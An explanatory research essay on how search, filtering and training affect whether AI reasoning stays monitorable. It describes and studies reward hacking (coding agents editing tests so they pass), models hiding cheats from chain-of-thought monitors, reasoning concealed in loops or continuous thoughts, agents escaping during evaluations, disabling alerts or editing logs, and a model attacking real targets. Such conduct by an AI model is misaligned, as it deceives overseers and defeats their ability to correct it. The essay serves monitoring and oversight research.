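Some evaluators score only task success, by running tests or checking an answer without reading the reasoning. Selecting for their scores increases cheating if cheating raises the score, but what the reasoning says doesn't directly affect the score. It could still matter indirectly, because Baker and colleagues suggest that complex cheats are harder to carry out without reasoning about them explicitly. If stated cheats succeed twice as often as silent ones, an 8 to 2 ratio of stated to silent cheats becomes 16 to 2 among the successful ones, so 89% are stated instead of 80%.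 This kind of evaluator could therefore make the returned cheats a little easier to spot while making cheating much more common.

The search may score paths by **how good the reasoning looks**, using a process reward model or a language model that grades each step. This grader reads the same text as a monitor, and it may give a low score to a step that proposes changing the tests because this looks like poor programming. If it scores stated cheats lowest and silent cheats highest, the system will return a cheat in 7.8% of runs, all silent, as it did with the monitor. This would happen without anyone setting up a filter, and the log might show only a low number next to each stated cheat.

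Such an evaluator could also make honest reasoning misleading. If it gives higher scores to confident wording, the search will return paths that express less doubt than the model usually does, and a reader will overestimate how sure the model was. Wang and colleagues found that changes of phrasing can alter a score, which makes this plausible, but they did not test confident wording.

The monitor can itself serve as the evaluator, with the program returning the trace the monitor rates least suspicious. If silent cheats and honest traces look equally innocent to the monitor, the system returns a cheat in about 2.2% of runs, compared with 34% without a monitor. But if silent cheats look even slightly more innocent, perhaps because honest traces discuss the tests in more detail, the program always picks them over honest traces and the rate rises back to 7.8%.

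Baker and colleagues tested something close to this by simulating a program that drew up to 32 solutions from a coding agent, stopping when a GPT-4o monitor accepted one. The monitor read only the chain of thought. The researchers could measure cheating separately by undoing the agent's changes to the tests and checking whether its solution still passed.

For an agent that had never trained against the monitor, the rate of accepted cheats stayed low. However, midway through the agent's training, the monitor often rejected all 32 solutions because the agent cheated often and openly. This is good evidence that a filter can reduce cheating at run time. But Baker and colleagues explain that if a monitor misses some bad behaviour, what remains after filtering will be adversarial to that monitor, even if the agent never tried to fool it.

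### When the search finds the evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator's score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, so a search for the highest score will also find outputs that the evaluator overrates. Baker and colleagues recall that in 1902 the government in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying a bounty for rat tails, and people began to farm rats. Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when pursuing a score starts to reduce what the score was supposed to measure.

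A small calculation shows how it can arise in best-of-n. Suppose half of a model's solutions are correct. The evaluator detects almost all the wrong ones, but 1% of all solutions are wrong and still get the top score. The system returns a correct solution when at least one of the *n* solutions is correct and none is from that 1%.

| Solutions drawn | At least one is correct | The returned one is correct |
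|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 98% | 93% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 53% |

The search does best when it draws six candidate solutions. With 64, it does hardly better than with one, although a correct solution is almost certainly among those it discards. An overseer should therefore trust a high score less when the program chose from more candidates. A monitor may not help if it is a similar model to the evaluator, since it could overrate the same flawed solutions.

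Measurements show a milder problem than this calculation does. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues in which the chance that at least one sample was correct kept rising with more samples, while the results of majority voting and reward-model selection levelled off. These methods therefore failed to pick many of the correct answers, but the study does not show that the returned answers got worse, as they would under over-optimisation.

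Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments suggest the same. On the competition problems, best-of-n solved 35.2% and the weighted vote solved 37.2%, with the same average amount of text. Best-of-n always picks the top-scoring solution, even if the evaluator overrates it, whereas in a weighted vote several moderately good solutions can outweigh it. The gap is only ten problems out of 500, and on the easier GSM8K set best-of-n was ahead by 0.2 percentage points.

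Wang and colleagues' tests with less noisy evaluators are stronger evidence that scoring errors did harm. They had trained the original evaluator on estimates from a limited number of trial continuations, which made its scores noisy. They warn that a search guided by such scores can get trapped in a branch that looks good locally. When they applied only their remedies for noisy scores, without merging duplicate nodes, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.4% to 84.7% for best-first search and from 83.8% to 85.4% for Monte Carlo tree search. The generator was the same, so the improvement came from better scores.

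These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and the evaluators simple. Better evaluators make fewer mistakes, but a wider search has more chances to find each remaining mistake. None of these experiments tested whether high-scoring reasoning misled readers.

### From selecting traces to training on them

Selecting among traces at run time doesn't change the model itself. If a developer removes the evaluator and the monitor, the model in the four-trace example goes back to producing 90% honest traces, 8% stated cheats and 2% silent cheats. But developers also use search to produce training data. Wei and colleagues describe how a model can learn from the reasoning a search selected and later produce similar reasoning without the search.

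Suppose a developer trains the example model on the paths that the monitored search returned, and the model learns to reproduce them exactly. Now 92.2% of its traces are honest, 7.8% are silent cheats, and none are stated cheats. A second search with four draws returns a silent cheat in 28% of runs, the same rate as a single search with 16 draws. Another round of training and search raises the rate to 73%.

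Real training would not copy the selected traces so exactly. But the calculation shows that run-time selection leaves the stated cheats in the log for an overseer to find, while after training on the selected traces they may be missing from the log too, because the model no longer writes them.

In the best-known experiment on this problem, Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent on small programs with failing tests, rewarding it for making the tests pass. The agent could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. It learned to cheat increasingly often, and it described the cheating so openly in its chain of thought that a GPT-4o monitor, which read only that, caught almost all of it by halfway through training.

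They then trained another agent that was rewarded only if it passed the tests and did not trigger the monitor. It cheated less and produced more genuine solutions. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. Without the separate check on the tests, it would have looked to the researchers as if the agent had stopped cheating.

Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the original agent and cheated no more. But when the researchers applied their 32-sample filter to both agents, this agent's rate of accepted cheats rose quickly from about a quarter of the way through training, while the other agent's rate stayed low.

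Baker and colleagues also explain why training can have a different result from filtering. A filter can only choose among the traces that a fixed model writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. The remaining good and bad behaviour can therefore grow or shrink depending on which is easier to learn and earns more reward, so silent cheating that was rare at the start can become common.

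The experiment was limited in that the agent was not a frontier model, the cheats were simple, and the monitor didn't see the agent's actions. A monitor that had read the edits to the tests might well have caught many of the cheats. Even so, Baker and colleagues concluded from the result that it may be safer to leave chains of thought unrestricted and use them only for monitoring.

OpenAI has since committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. It is less clear how such a commitment would apply to a search whose evaluator scores the reasoning at run time. Like training, this selects for some text over other text, but it doesn't change the model's weights. The concern would be stronger if a developer later trained on the selected paths.

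### How well models can control their reasoning text

If a model always stated its cheats in its reasoning, a filter that removed stated cheats would leave none. The amount of cheating that gets through therefore depends on how often the model cheats without saying so, which could become more common if models get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. Each of the 13 models that OpenAI tested followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of its traces. The traces often included a statement that the model was failing to comply, after which it continued to fail.

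Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that this control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time. It also noted that following instructions about style is only a proxy for what a model with harmful goals could do.

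A low score is less reassuring for a search than for a single chain, because a search can pick out a trace that follows an instruction even if the model rarely produces one. If a model follows an instruction in 15.4% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of four traces follows it is 49%, and with 16 traces it is 93%. An evaluator that selects for such traces could then return one nearly every time. At 0.1%, even 16 traces would give a chance of only 1.6%. These figures assume the same rate on every task. If the model always follows the instruction on some tasks and never on others, drawing more traces makes no difference.

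Later models have surpassed the March results. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra's system card gives it a score of 60.9% for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 1.7%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

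In some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitoring, according to Inc. Russia's report on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers treat this control as an indirect sign of risk. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra says that the company found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and that the worrying results come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors.

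The same overview reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment and has other tests that support that view. But a model that is less likely to write incriminating reasoning could also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour, so the number of flags alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

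If the silent share did grow, a monitored search would return more cheats even if the total amount of cheating stayed the same. Suppose the example model still cheats in 10% of traces but states only half of its cheats. Without a monitor, the four-trace search returns a cheat in 34% of runs, as before. With the monitor, it returns a silent cheat in 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% of runs instead of 7.8%.

### Measuring monitorability before and after selection

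No published study seems to have measured monitorability before and after best-of-n or beam selection. *Monitoring Monitorability* varied how long models reasoned, but not how a program chose among their reasoning traces. Baker and colleagues' 32-sample experiment comes closest, but it measured how often the accepted solutions involved cheating, not whether another monitor could have caught it.

Such a study now looks feasible because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets from OpenAI's evaluations and the code for g-mean². Researchers could draw 16 traces for each task and give a monitor one chosen at random, then the highest-scoring one. They could repeat this with evaluators that score success, the quality of the reasoning and how innocent the reasoning looks.

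In the four-trace example, a monitor that flags every stated cheat and nothing else has a g-mean² of 0.8 on single traces. Its score is the same when the evaluator scores only success, even though cheating has risen from 10% to 34%. After the filter, its score is 0, even though cheating has fallen to 7.8%. The study would therefore have to report both the cheating rate and the monitor's score.

The random and selected traces would also have to come from the same prompt. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* found that tree search with GPT-4o-mini seemed to produce more correct candidates than independent sampling, but independent sampling matched it when given the same prompt. A prompt that asks for several short next steps could similarly change how much a model writes about its intentions, before an evaluator chooses between those steps.

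If a monitor had already filtered the traces, the researchers would need another way to detect cheating, such as undoing changes to the tests. The same monitor can't be used to measure the cheating it missed, because it has already accepted every trace that reaches the evaluator.

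## What if the model searches within one chain of thought, or without text?

In the searches described so far, a separate program calls the model, so every discarded branch exists as text that someone could save. A model can also search by itself. It can write a step, abandon it and go back to try another within one chain of thought. Or it can compare several steps inside its layers and write down only the one it selects.

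### A tree written as one sequence

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write out a whole search as a single text. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with a different target each game. The trace below is a depth-first search for a way to make 16 from 11, 22, 78 and 96, adapted from an example in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025).

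```
96 − 78 = 18    leaves 11, 22, 18
22 − 11 = 11    leaves 18, 11
18 − 11 = 7     not 16
go back to 18, 11
18 + 11 = 29    not 16
go back to 11, 22, 18
18 − 11 = 7     leaves 22, 7
22 − 7 = 15     not 16
go back to 22, 7
22 + 7 = 29     not 16
go back to 11, 22, 18
22 / 11 = 2     leaves 18, 2
18 − 2 = 16     target reached
```

The "go back" lines are enough to rebuild the tree:

```
11, 22, 78, 96
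└─ 96 − 78 = 18
   ├─ 22 − 11 = 11
   │  ├─ 18 − 11 = 7     fails
   │  └─ 18 + 11 = 29    fails
   ├─ 18 − 11 = 7
   │  ├─ 22 − 7 = 15     fails
   │  └─ 22 + 7 = 29     fails
   └─ 22 / 11 = 2
      └─ 18 − 2 = 16     succeeds
```

Three of the nine equations in the trace lead to the answer. An external search that returned only its path would show just those three. A monitor that reads this chain of thought gets all nine without a separate log.

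The trace still omits part of the search. It never tries 18 × 11 = 198, presumably because the program that wrote it pruned that option with a rule of thumb about distance to the target. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left such rules and the node scores out of the text. They included the current numbers, the target, the backtracking and the choice of where to go next. A monitor can therefore see which branch the search took but not why.

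The order of the search can also change the steps the model writes. When an external program runs the search, it normally gives the model only the path to the current node, so traversal order doesn't change the steps. When the model writes out the search itself, its context includes everything it has already written. By the time it writes 22 / 11 = 2, that includes four wrong totals from two other branches. In breadth-first order, the context would include the two sibling equations but none of those totals, so the probabilities for the next step could differ even with the same random seed.

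An abandoned plan can therefore keep influencing the model, as o3's failed attempts to cheat did in Gerson and Aditya's replays. If a model proposes rewriting the tests and then drops the idea, a monitor can read the proposal, but the model can also return to the idea.

### Training a model to write its search

Gandhi and colleagues used 12 programs, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search, to generate 500,000 searches as text. About 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on all the searches, including the failed ones, and it solved 51% of new problems. The same kind of model trained on 500,000 correct solutions, which showed only the steps that led to the answer, solved 26%.

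The trained model's searches only partly matched those of any one program. Gandhi and colleagues measured how far its searches overlapped with each program's, where 1 would mean that both visited the same states. The overlap was highest with a depth-first program, at 0.57, and lowest with a breadth-first program that kept five nodes, at 0.27. An overseer who knew all 12 programs could not have predicted the model's route from any one of them.

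Further training with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by five or six percentage points and changed which states the model visited. Both training methods shifted its searches towards states favoured by programs that aimed for factors of the target. With the method that also accounted for text length, its searches overlapped less with those of the original programs overall. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 programs could solve. The model was tiny and the text followed a strict format, so this is weak evidence about how a large model's search might change under reward.

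To test whether a written search is a good use of computation, Qin and colleagues trained one small model on depth-first search traces and another on correct solutions only. The first searched in sequence within one long text. The second wrote many independent solutions, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of them was correct. With equal computation, the second model solved more Countdown problems, while the first solved more hard Sudoku puzzles.

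They attribute the difference mainly to depth. Countdown with four numbers takes three steps, while their Sudoku puzzles had 50 to 60 empty cells. When they joined two Countdown problems into a longer one, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells in advance narrowed the gap for the larger of two models, but the result for the smaller one was unclear.

Long texts also take more computation, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. By Qin and colleagues' formula, attention takes about eight times as much computation for one text of 4,096 tokens as for eight texts of 512 tokens combined. A developer with shallow problems and limited computation therefore has reason to prefer parallel attempts. An overseer who receives only the winning attempt then doesn't see the failures that a written search would have shown.

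No search order reliably produced short and correct traces on Countdown. Breadth-first search that kept few nodes produced short traces but missed more solutions, and keeping more nodes found more solutions but made the traces longer. The lengths of depth-first traces were spread more evenly. Some of the shortest were failures, in which the program had pruned the correct path early and then run out of options, so a monitor can't assume that a short trace means the problem was easy.

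### Marking the branches

A third arrangement lies between external search and a single long text. In *TSLM* (tree-structured language modeling), Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to write several next steps from a node and end each with one of three special tokens, which mark the step as worth continuing, a dead end, or the goal. A program reads these tokens, copies each promising branch into its own sequence, and has the model continue them separately.

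The model therefore both generates and evaluates steps in the same text. When it writes a step, its context contains the path leading to that step and the earlier alternatives at the same node, but nothing from other parts of the tree.

| Method | Game of 24 | Large grid mazes | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one correct solution | 17% | 33.0% | 55.8% |
| Trained on the whole search as one text | 47% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
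| Tree-structured model | 100% | 91.5% | 61.6% |
| Tree of Thoughts, up to 100 answers | 32% | 42.7% | 62.3% |

The maze column tests whether the method carries over to harder problems, because the training mazes were at most 10 by 10 and the test mazes went up to 20 by 20. The last row uses a lenient standard for the external search, which got credit if any of its first 100 finished answers was correct. The two tree methods performed about equally well on school mathematics. The tree-structured model also stopped without an answer on 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 problems, while the models trained on single texts almost always invented an answer.

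The order of traversal matters less here than in a single long text. Kim and colleagues expanded the same kind of tree both breadth-first and depth-first, and on GSM8K the first answer was right 61.3% of the time with breadth-first expansion and 63.1% with depth-first. Since a step's context excludes the other subtrees, the earlier argument about seeds should also hold here, except that the alternatives at a node depend on the order in which the model lists them.

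The marks help a monitor because a rejected step stays in the text with the model's verdict beside it, whereas an external search records this only in its log. But the verdict is a single token, so it gives no reason. If the model marked a plan to edit the tests as a dead end, an overseer could not tell whether it rejected the plan as improper or as unworkable. Each branch also continues in its own sequence, so the program still has to save the branches it doesn't return if a monitor is to see them.

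### Whether the written search is the real one

A written search helps an overseer most if the model's answer depends on the steps it writes. The evidence on whether it does is indirect and mixed.

Some evidence suggests that written backtracking influences a model's final answer. In Bogdan and colleagues' resampling experiments, replacing sentences that backtrack affected the answer more than replacing calculations did.

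In other cases the text contains more search than the model uses. For example, an overseer who read the traces from the four-in-a-row games would overestimate the models' foresight.

A model can also do more search than its text shows. Qin and colleagues trained a version of their Countdown model on traces that left out one step of the search, reasoning that the model could work out that step internally. It solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the model that wrote every step, though it missed 19 that the other model solved.

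The text may also omit the model's reason for turning back. In Macar and colleagues' tests, a hint that the traces never mentioned made the model write "Wait" less often, so something outside the written argument affected how often it reconsidered. A written branch was in the model's context, so a monitor knows it could have influenced what followed. Finding out whether it did requires an experiment, such as deleting the branch and sampling again.

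### Search without text

When a model writes a token, it reduces a lot of internal calculation to one word or part of a word. The alternatives it was considering are lost, except where later calculations can recover them. *Continuous thoughts* avoid that reduction. In Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, the model passes its internal result, a long list of numbers, directly back in as the next input, without writing any text for those steps.

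Such a list can hold several candidate steps at once. Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 again, and suppose in a toy version that (1, 0) stands for starting with 13 − 9 and (0, 1) for starting with 10 − 4. The list (0.6, 0.4) then represents both openings, with more weight on the first. The next pass through the model could develop both and shift the weights to (0.2, 0.8) if the second looked better. The model wouldn't have to write an equation until after several passes. It would be doing something like a breadth-first search without writing down the nodes. Real models use thousands of numbers per step, which is enough to hold many candidates, but that doesn't show that a given model uses them this way.

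A developer can save the lists of numbers, and researchers can try to interpret them. But a monitor that reads text has nothing to read. The necessity argument from Korbak and colleagues is also much weaker here, because the model no longer has to put a long series of dependent steps into words.

*Opaque serial depth* is roughly the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that an architecture allows before the model must produce something readable. An ordinary model with 48 layers has a depth of 48 layers between one token and the next. If it produced ten continuous thoughts before writing a token, it would go through its layers once for each thought and once for the token, for a depth of 11 × 48 = 528. Layers are a crude unit because each contains several operations, but they show how the two depths compare.

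*Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, asks AI companies to report this depth, a measure it takes from Google DeepMind. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best models available to the public six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the reports. They wouldn't need to see the architecture, because interviews with staff and a route for whistleblowers could be enough. A company could also state the depth as a multiple of some open model's, to reveal less about its own design.

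Depth describes only what an architecture permits, so it can't show what a particular model does. It also misses some hidden communication. Redwood Research points out that models can share stored calculations with each other while the depth hardly increases. A search program that passed branches between copies of a model as stored calculations could keep a perfect record of its decisions but no readable record of the model's thoughts. Redwood therefore also wants companies to measure how well their models perform without written reasoning, and to test how far models can hide their reasoning by training them to do it.

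### What happened when researchers added loops

A *looped* model runs its calculation through the same layers several times before it writes each token, which increases its depth without adding parameters. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used two models from the Ouro family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, because their number of loops can be changed without retraining. The larger model has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, for an effective depth of 192 layers. Wang and colleagues also tried six and eight loops, and eight loops give an effective depth of 384 layers.

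In five of the eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that should affect the answer. A monitor then judged whether the chain of thought revealed that the model had relied on this information. In the stress tests, the prompt also told the model to hide that reliance or to avoid detection by a monitor.

The score adjusts for questions the model would have got right anyway. If it answers correctly 50% of the time without the guess and 80% with it, the guess accounts for at least 30 of every 80 correct answers, or 37.5%. If the monitor flags 30% of the correct answers, the score is 0.30 / 0.375 = 80%. Scores are capped at 100%.

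Monitorability fell on three of the eight tasks. The table compares the smaller model at four loops and at eight, when it was instructed to conceal.

| Task | Monitorability | Correct answers | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

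The model wrote slightly more with eight loops, so a lack of text does not explain why the monitor missed the guess. Across all the tasks, both models and both stress tests, changes in monitorability did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or length. On the other five tasks, the chain of thought stayed about as revealing as before.

In one logic puzzle, for example, the model had to match five chapter titles to five students. With four loops, its reasoning contained 22 passages that drew on the user's guess, and it openly considered how to reach that answer without seeming to rely on it. With six loops, there were 6 such passages, which used the guess as a check. With eight, there were none, and the final answer was the same.

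That example could mean that extra loops help a model conceal what it relies on, or that the model used the guess less. With only four runs per question, the score can't separate the two very precisely. Wang and colleagues also did not look for a search inside the loops, so the study doesn't show whether the model was comparing candidate steps there.

Their second comparison was more reassuring. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model that runs 22 layers twice, averaged 78.8% under the instruction to conceal. Six models without loops, roughly matched on parameters or depth, averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without that instruction, the looped model scored higher than all six. The models also differ in training data and other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping, but it is evidence against the view that looping alone makes a model hard to monitor. But Wang and colleagues also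 cite a September 2026 post in which Kuhn and colleagues found that, in one setting, recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones.

### Whether large models are moving this way

That study used small models, but the question matters most for the largest ones. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. Outside commentators have speculated that GPT-6 Astra uses loops. Wang and colleagues mention this speculation but suggest that Astra may instead be less monitorable because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer corrections to write down.

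According to Inc. Russia, a November 2026 OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps. The study linked this to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to capability. The researchers expect that overseers will have to add checks on actions, results and the network's internal processes. If they are right about the causes, a developer could preserve some readability by choosing a different architecture or training method, but the model would probably perform worse or cost more.

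Experts interviewed for the UK AI Security Institute's "Loss of Oversight" report disagreed about whether architectures with hidden reasoning will prevail. These architectures have commercial appeal because extra depth can improve a model without making it larger, and writing fewer tokens saves time. But few openly available looped models reason well, and most are small. Companies that rely on monitoring would also have to find a replacement for it if they switched.

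### What each kind of search leaves behind

| Where the search happens | Where the failed branches are | What an overseer must do to get them | Effect of order on later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| External program | In separate model calls | Save the search log | Usually none |
| One chain of thought | In the chain itself | Keep the chain whole | Every earlier branch can affect later steps |
| Tree with marked branches | In separate sequences, each step with a verdict | Save all the sequences | Only earlier alternatives on the path |
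| Inside the model | In lists of numbers | Save and interpret the numbers | Unknown, since no text records an order |

A single chain of thought is the most convenient form for a monitor that reads text, provided the developer doesn't shorten or summarise it first. An external search can supply more, including the scores and the branches that a model would have discarded without mentioning, but only if someone keeps the log.

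A program might also combine these kinds of search by running an external search with a model that does most of its reasoning between tokens. In the earlier example with 88 thoughts, the log would still contain all 88 equations, but not any comparisons the model made before proposing each one. An overseer could test for this by running the same tasks with written reasoning switched off. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that GPT-6 Astra can already solve complex problems without written reasoning. On tasks where accuracy barely drops, a log with no warning signs is weak evidence that the model considered nothing worrying.

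## What do deployed systems record and show, and how should an overseer read it?

A company can save every branch of an external search and still show its users only the answer, so how much of the search is visible depends on whether the viewer is a user, one of the developer's own monitors or an outside evaluator. For a product that reasons in parallel or runs several agents, an overseer also needs to know whether the system branches at all, whether it returns one branch or merges several, and whether any promise to monitor the model's reasoning covers the discarded branches. If a document omits this, the overseer can't conclude that nobody reads the discarded branches, since a company may monitor more than it describes.

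### Who can read the reasoning

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, declines to recommend public disclosure of internal chains of thought. The stated reason is that a public audience would push developers to tidy up the reasoning, which could make it less faithful. By inference, the argument applies even more strongly to discarded branches, which are likely to contain the text a company would least like to publish. But the argument only concerns who should read the text, so it gives no reason to delete it.

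The developer's monitors have access to much more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of internal monitoring, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives more detail. First, classifiers that take little compute check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the available transcripts from all the agent's context windows and can run code to check the evidence. On sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

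According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI now monitors models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment where they use tools. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the incident began in internal security evaluations where these monitors were not yet running. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. No independent validation of this reconstruction has been published.

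These accounts give coverage by run, evaluation and environment. For a tree search, an overseer would also need to know whether the reviewer's transcript includes the candidates the program dropped. It could include all of them if every branch runs as a separate agent, or none if the transcript holds only the context the program kept.

Outside evaluators' access to a model's reasoning depends on the company and the model. METR received raw reasoning for GPT-5 but only summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) read raw chains of thought when it investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real targets during a test.

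Developers can also restrict which models evaluators use to monitor transcripts. At OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI models to monitor the GPT-5 transcripts that included reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily made a similar request to AISI, which said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Under such a restriction, an evaluator with a complete search log still couldn't choose the most suitable monitor for it.

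### What a search log needs to contain

AISI divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. To reconstruct a run, an investigator needs considerably more information than the text of the thoughts.

| What the log records | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each node and its parent | Redraw the tree |
| The full prompt, model version and sampling settings | See what the model was working from, and sample again from the same point |
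| The text of the thought and its seed | Read the thought even if the seed no longer reproduces it |
| The evaluator's prompt, output and score | Find out what the score measured |
| The program's decision and the reason for it | Tell a rejected idea from one the program had no room for |
| Tool calls, their results and the state of the files | Trace what a branch changed |
| The rule for choosing the answer, and any tie-break | Explain why the system returned this path |
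| The text shown to the user | Compare it with the returned path |

Take a program that asks for eight ways to repair some faulty code and keeps the best five. One entry in its log might look like this:

```
node         17 (parent: 4)
prompt       saved in full
model        version, temperature, seed 88213
thought      Change the failing test so that it passes.
evaluator    asked: "How likely is this step to make the tests pass?"
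score        0.71, sixth of eight
decision     dropped: the program keeps five
tool calls   none
```

The program dropped the thought about changing the test because five others scored higher, not because the evaluator penalized changing the test. It would have continued from that thought if it had kept six thoughts instead of five.

If the entry contained only "dropped", investigators couldn't tell this case from a rejection on principle, a removed duplicate or an exhausted budget. Adding the score without the evaluator's prompt would not help much, because 0.71 could be an estimate of success, a grade for programming style or a rating of how innocent the step looks. If the evaluator votes, the log must also include the rival candidates. If the evaluator is a trained network that outputs only a number, investigators need the network itself so they can delete the words about the test, score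 the thought again and see whether the score changes.

The log has to include actions as well as reasoning, because a log of reasoning alone can be empty. Financial Express reports that in some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, the model wrote no chain of thought and only called tools.

The program that runs the search should write the log somewhere the model's tools can't reach. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University lists an agent editing its own activity logs among the behaviours that current monitoring is likely to miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a related failure in which an agent disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered them. The agent had no apparent intent to hide anything.

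A good log also lets an overseer run experiments. OpenAI takes a recorded agent session, with identifying details removed, and has a model continue from the same context. If the model makes a tool call that isn't in the original session, another language model invents the response, using the earlier calls and a snapshot of the code. The same method would let an overseer continue a branch that the search had pruned and estimate what it would have led to. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may notice inconsistencies in the invented responses, suspect a test, and behave differently.

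AISI used a similar method with Mythos 5. Long-running agents periodically replace their earlier work with a summary to make room in the context. AISI edited such a summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, then had Mythos 5 continue from it. The rate of attacks did not fall. An investigator can repeat this kind of test on a search only if the log keeps both the summaries and the text they replaced.

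### How much of the log to read

In the breadth-first example, the model wrote 88 thoughts, of which the system returned 3 and discarded 85. Suppose that 3 of the discarded thoughts matter, perhaps because they propose tampering with a test. A monitor that reads only the returned path will see none of them. If it also reads 20 discarded thoughts at random, the chance that it reads at least one of the three is

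1 − (65 × 64 × 63) / (85 × 84 × 83) = 56%

The fraction is the chance that all three are among the 65 thoughts the monitor leaves unread. To raise its chance of reading at least one of the three from 56% to 95%, the monitor would have to read 54 of the 85 thoughts, so it might as well read them all.

Reading more also produces more false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless thoughts, and its mistakes are independent, it flags 1 − 0.999⁸⁸ = 8.4% of harmless runs when it reads all 88 thoughts in the log.

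| What the monitor reads | Thoughts read | Chance of reading one of the three | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The returned path | 3 | 0% | 0.3% |
| The path and 20 discarded thoughts | 23 | 56% | 2.3% |
| Everything | 88 | 100% | 8.4% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs each contain three such thoughts, and a monitor recognises every one it reads. If it read everything, it would catch all 100 runs but also flag about 830 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in nine would be real. If it read only the random sample, it would catch 56 runs, miss 44 and wrongly flag about 225, so about one flag in five would be real.

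Human attention limits how many flags are useful. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare the problem to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. In security operations centres, 71% of staff report burnout.

The 8.4% is probably too high for a real tree, because neighbouring branches share much of their text. A harmless phrase near the root may set off the monitor on 20 branches of the same run, so the false alarms fall in fewer runs. An overseer can also set the threshold for the run as a whole, as METR did in its tests by choosing the score above which a monitor would flag 5% of harmless runs. Applying a 5% false-alarm rate to each thought instead would flag 99% of harmless runs with 88 thoughts.

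Random samples are much better for measuring how common something is. If harmful proposals doubled from 1% to 2% of thoughts, a sample of 20 discarded thoughts from each of 1,000 runs would contain about 400 of them instead of about 200. The increase would be obvious in the sample as well as in the full logs.

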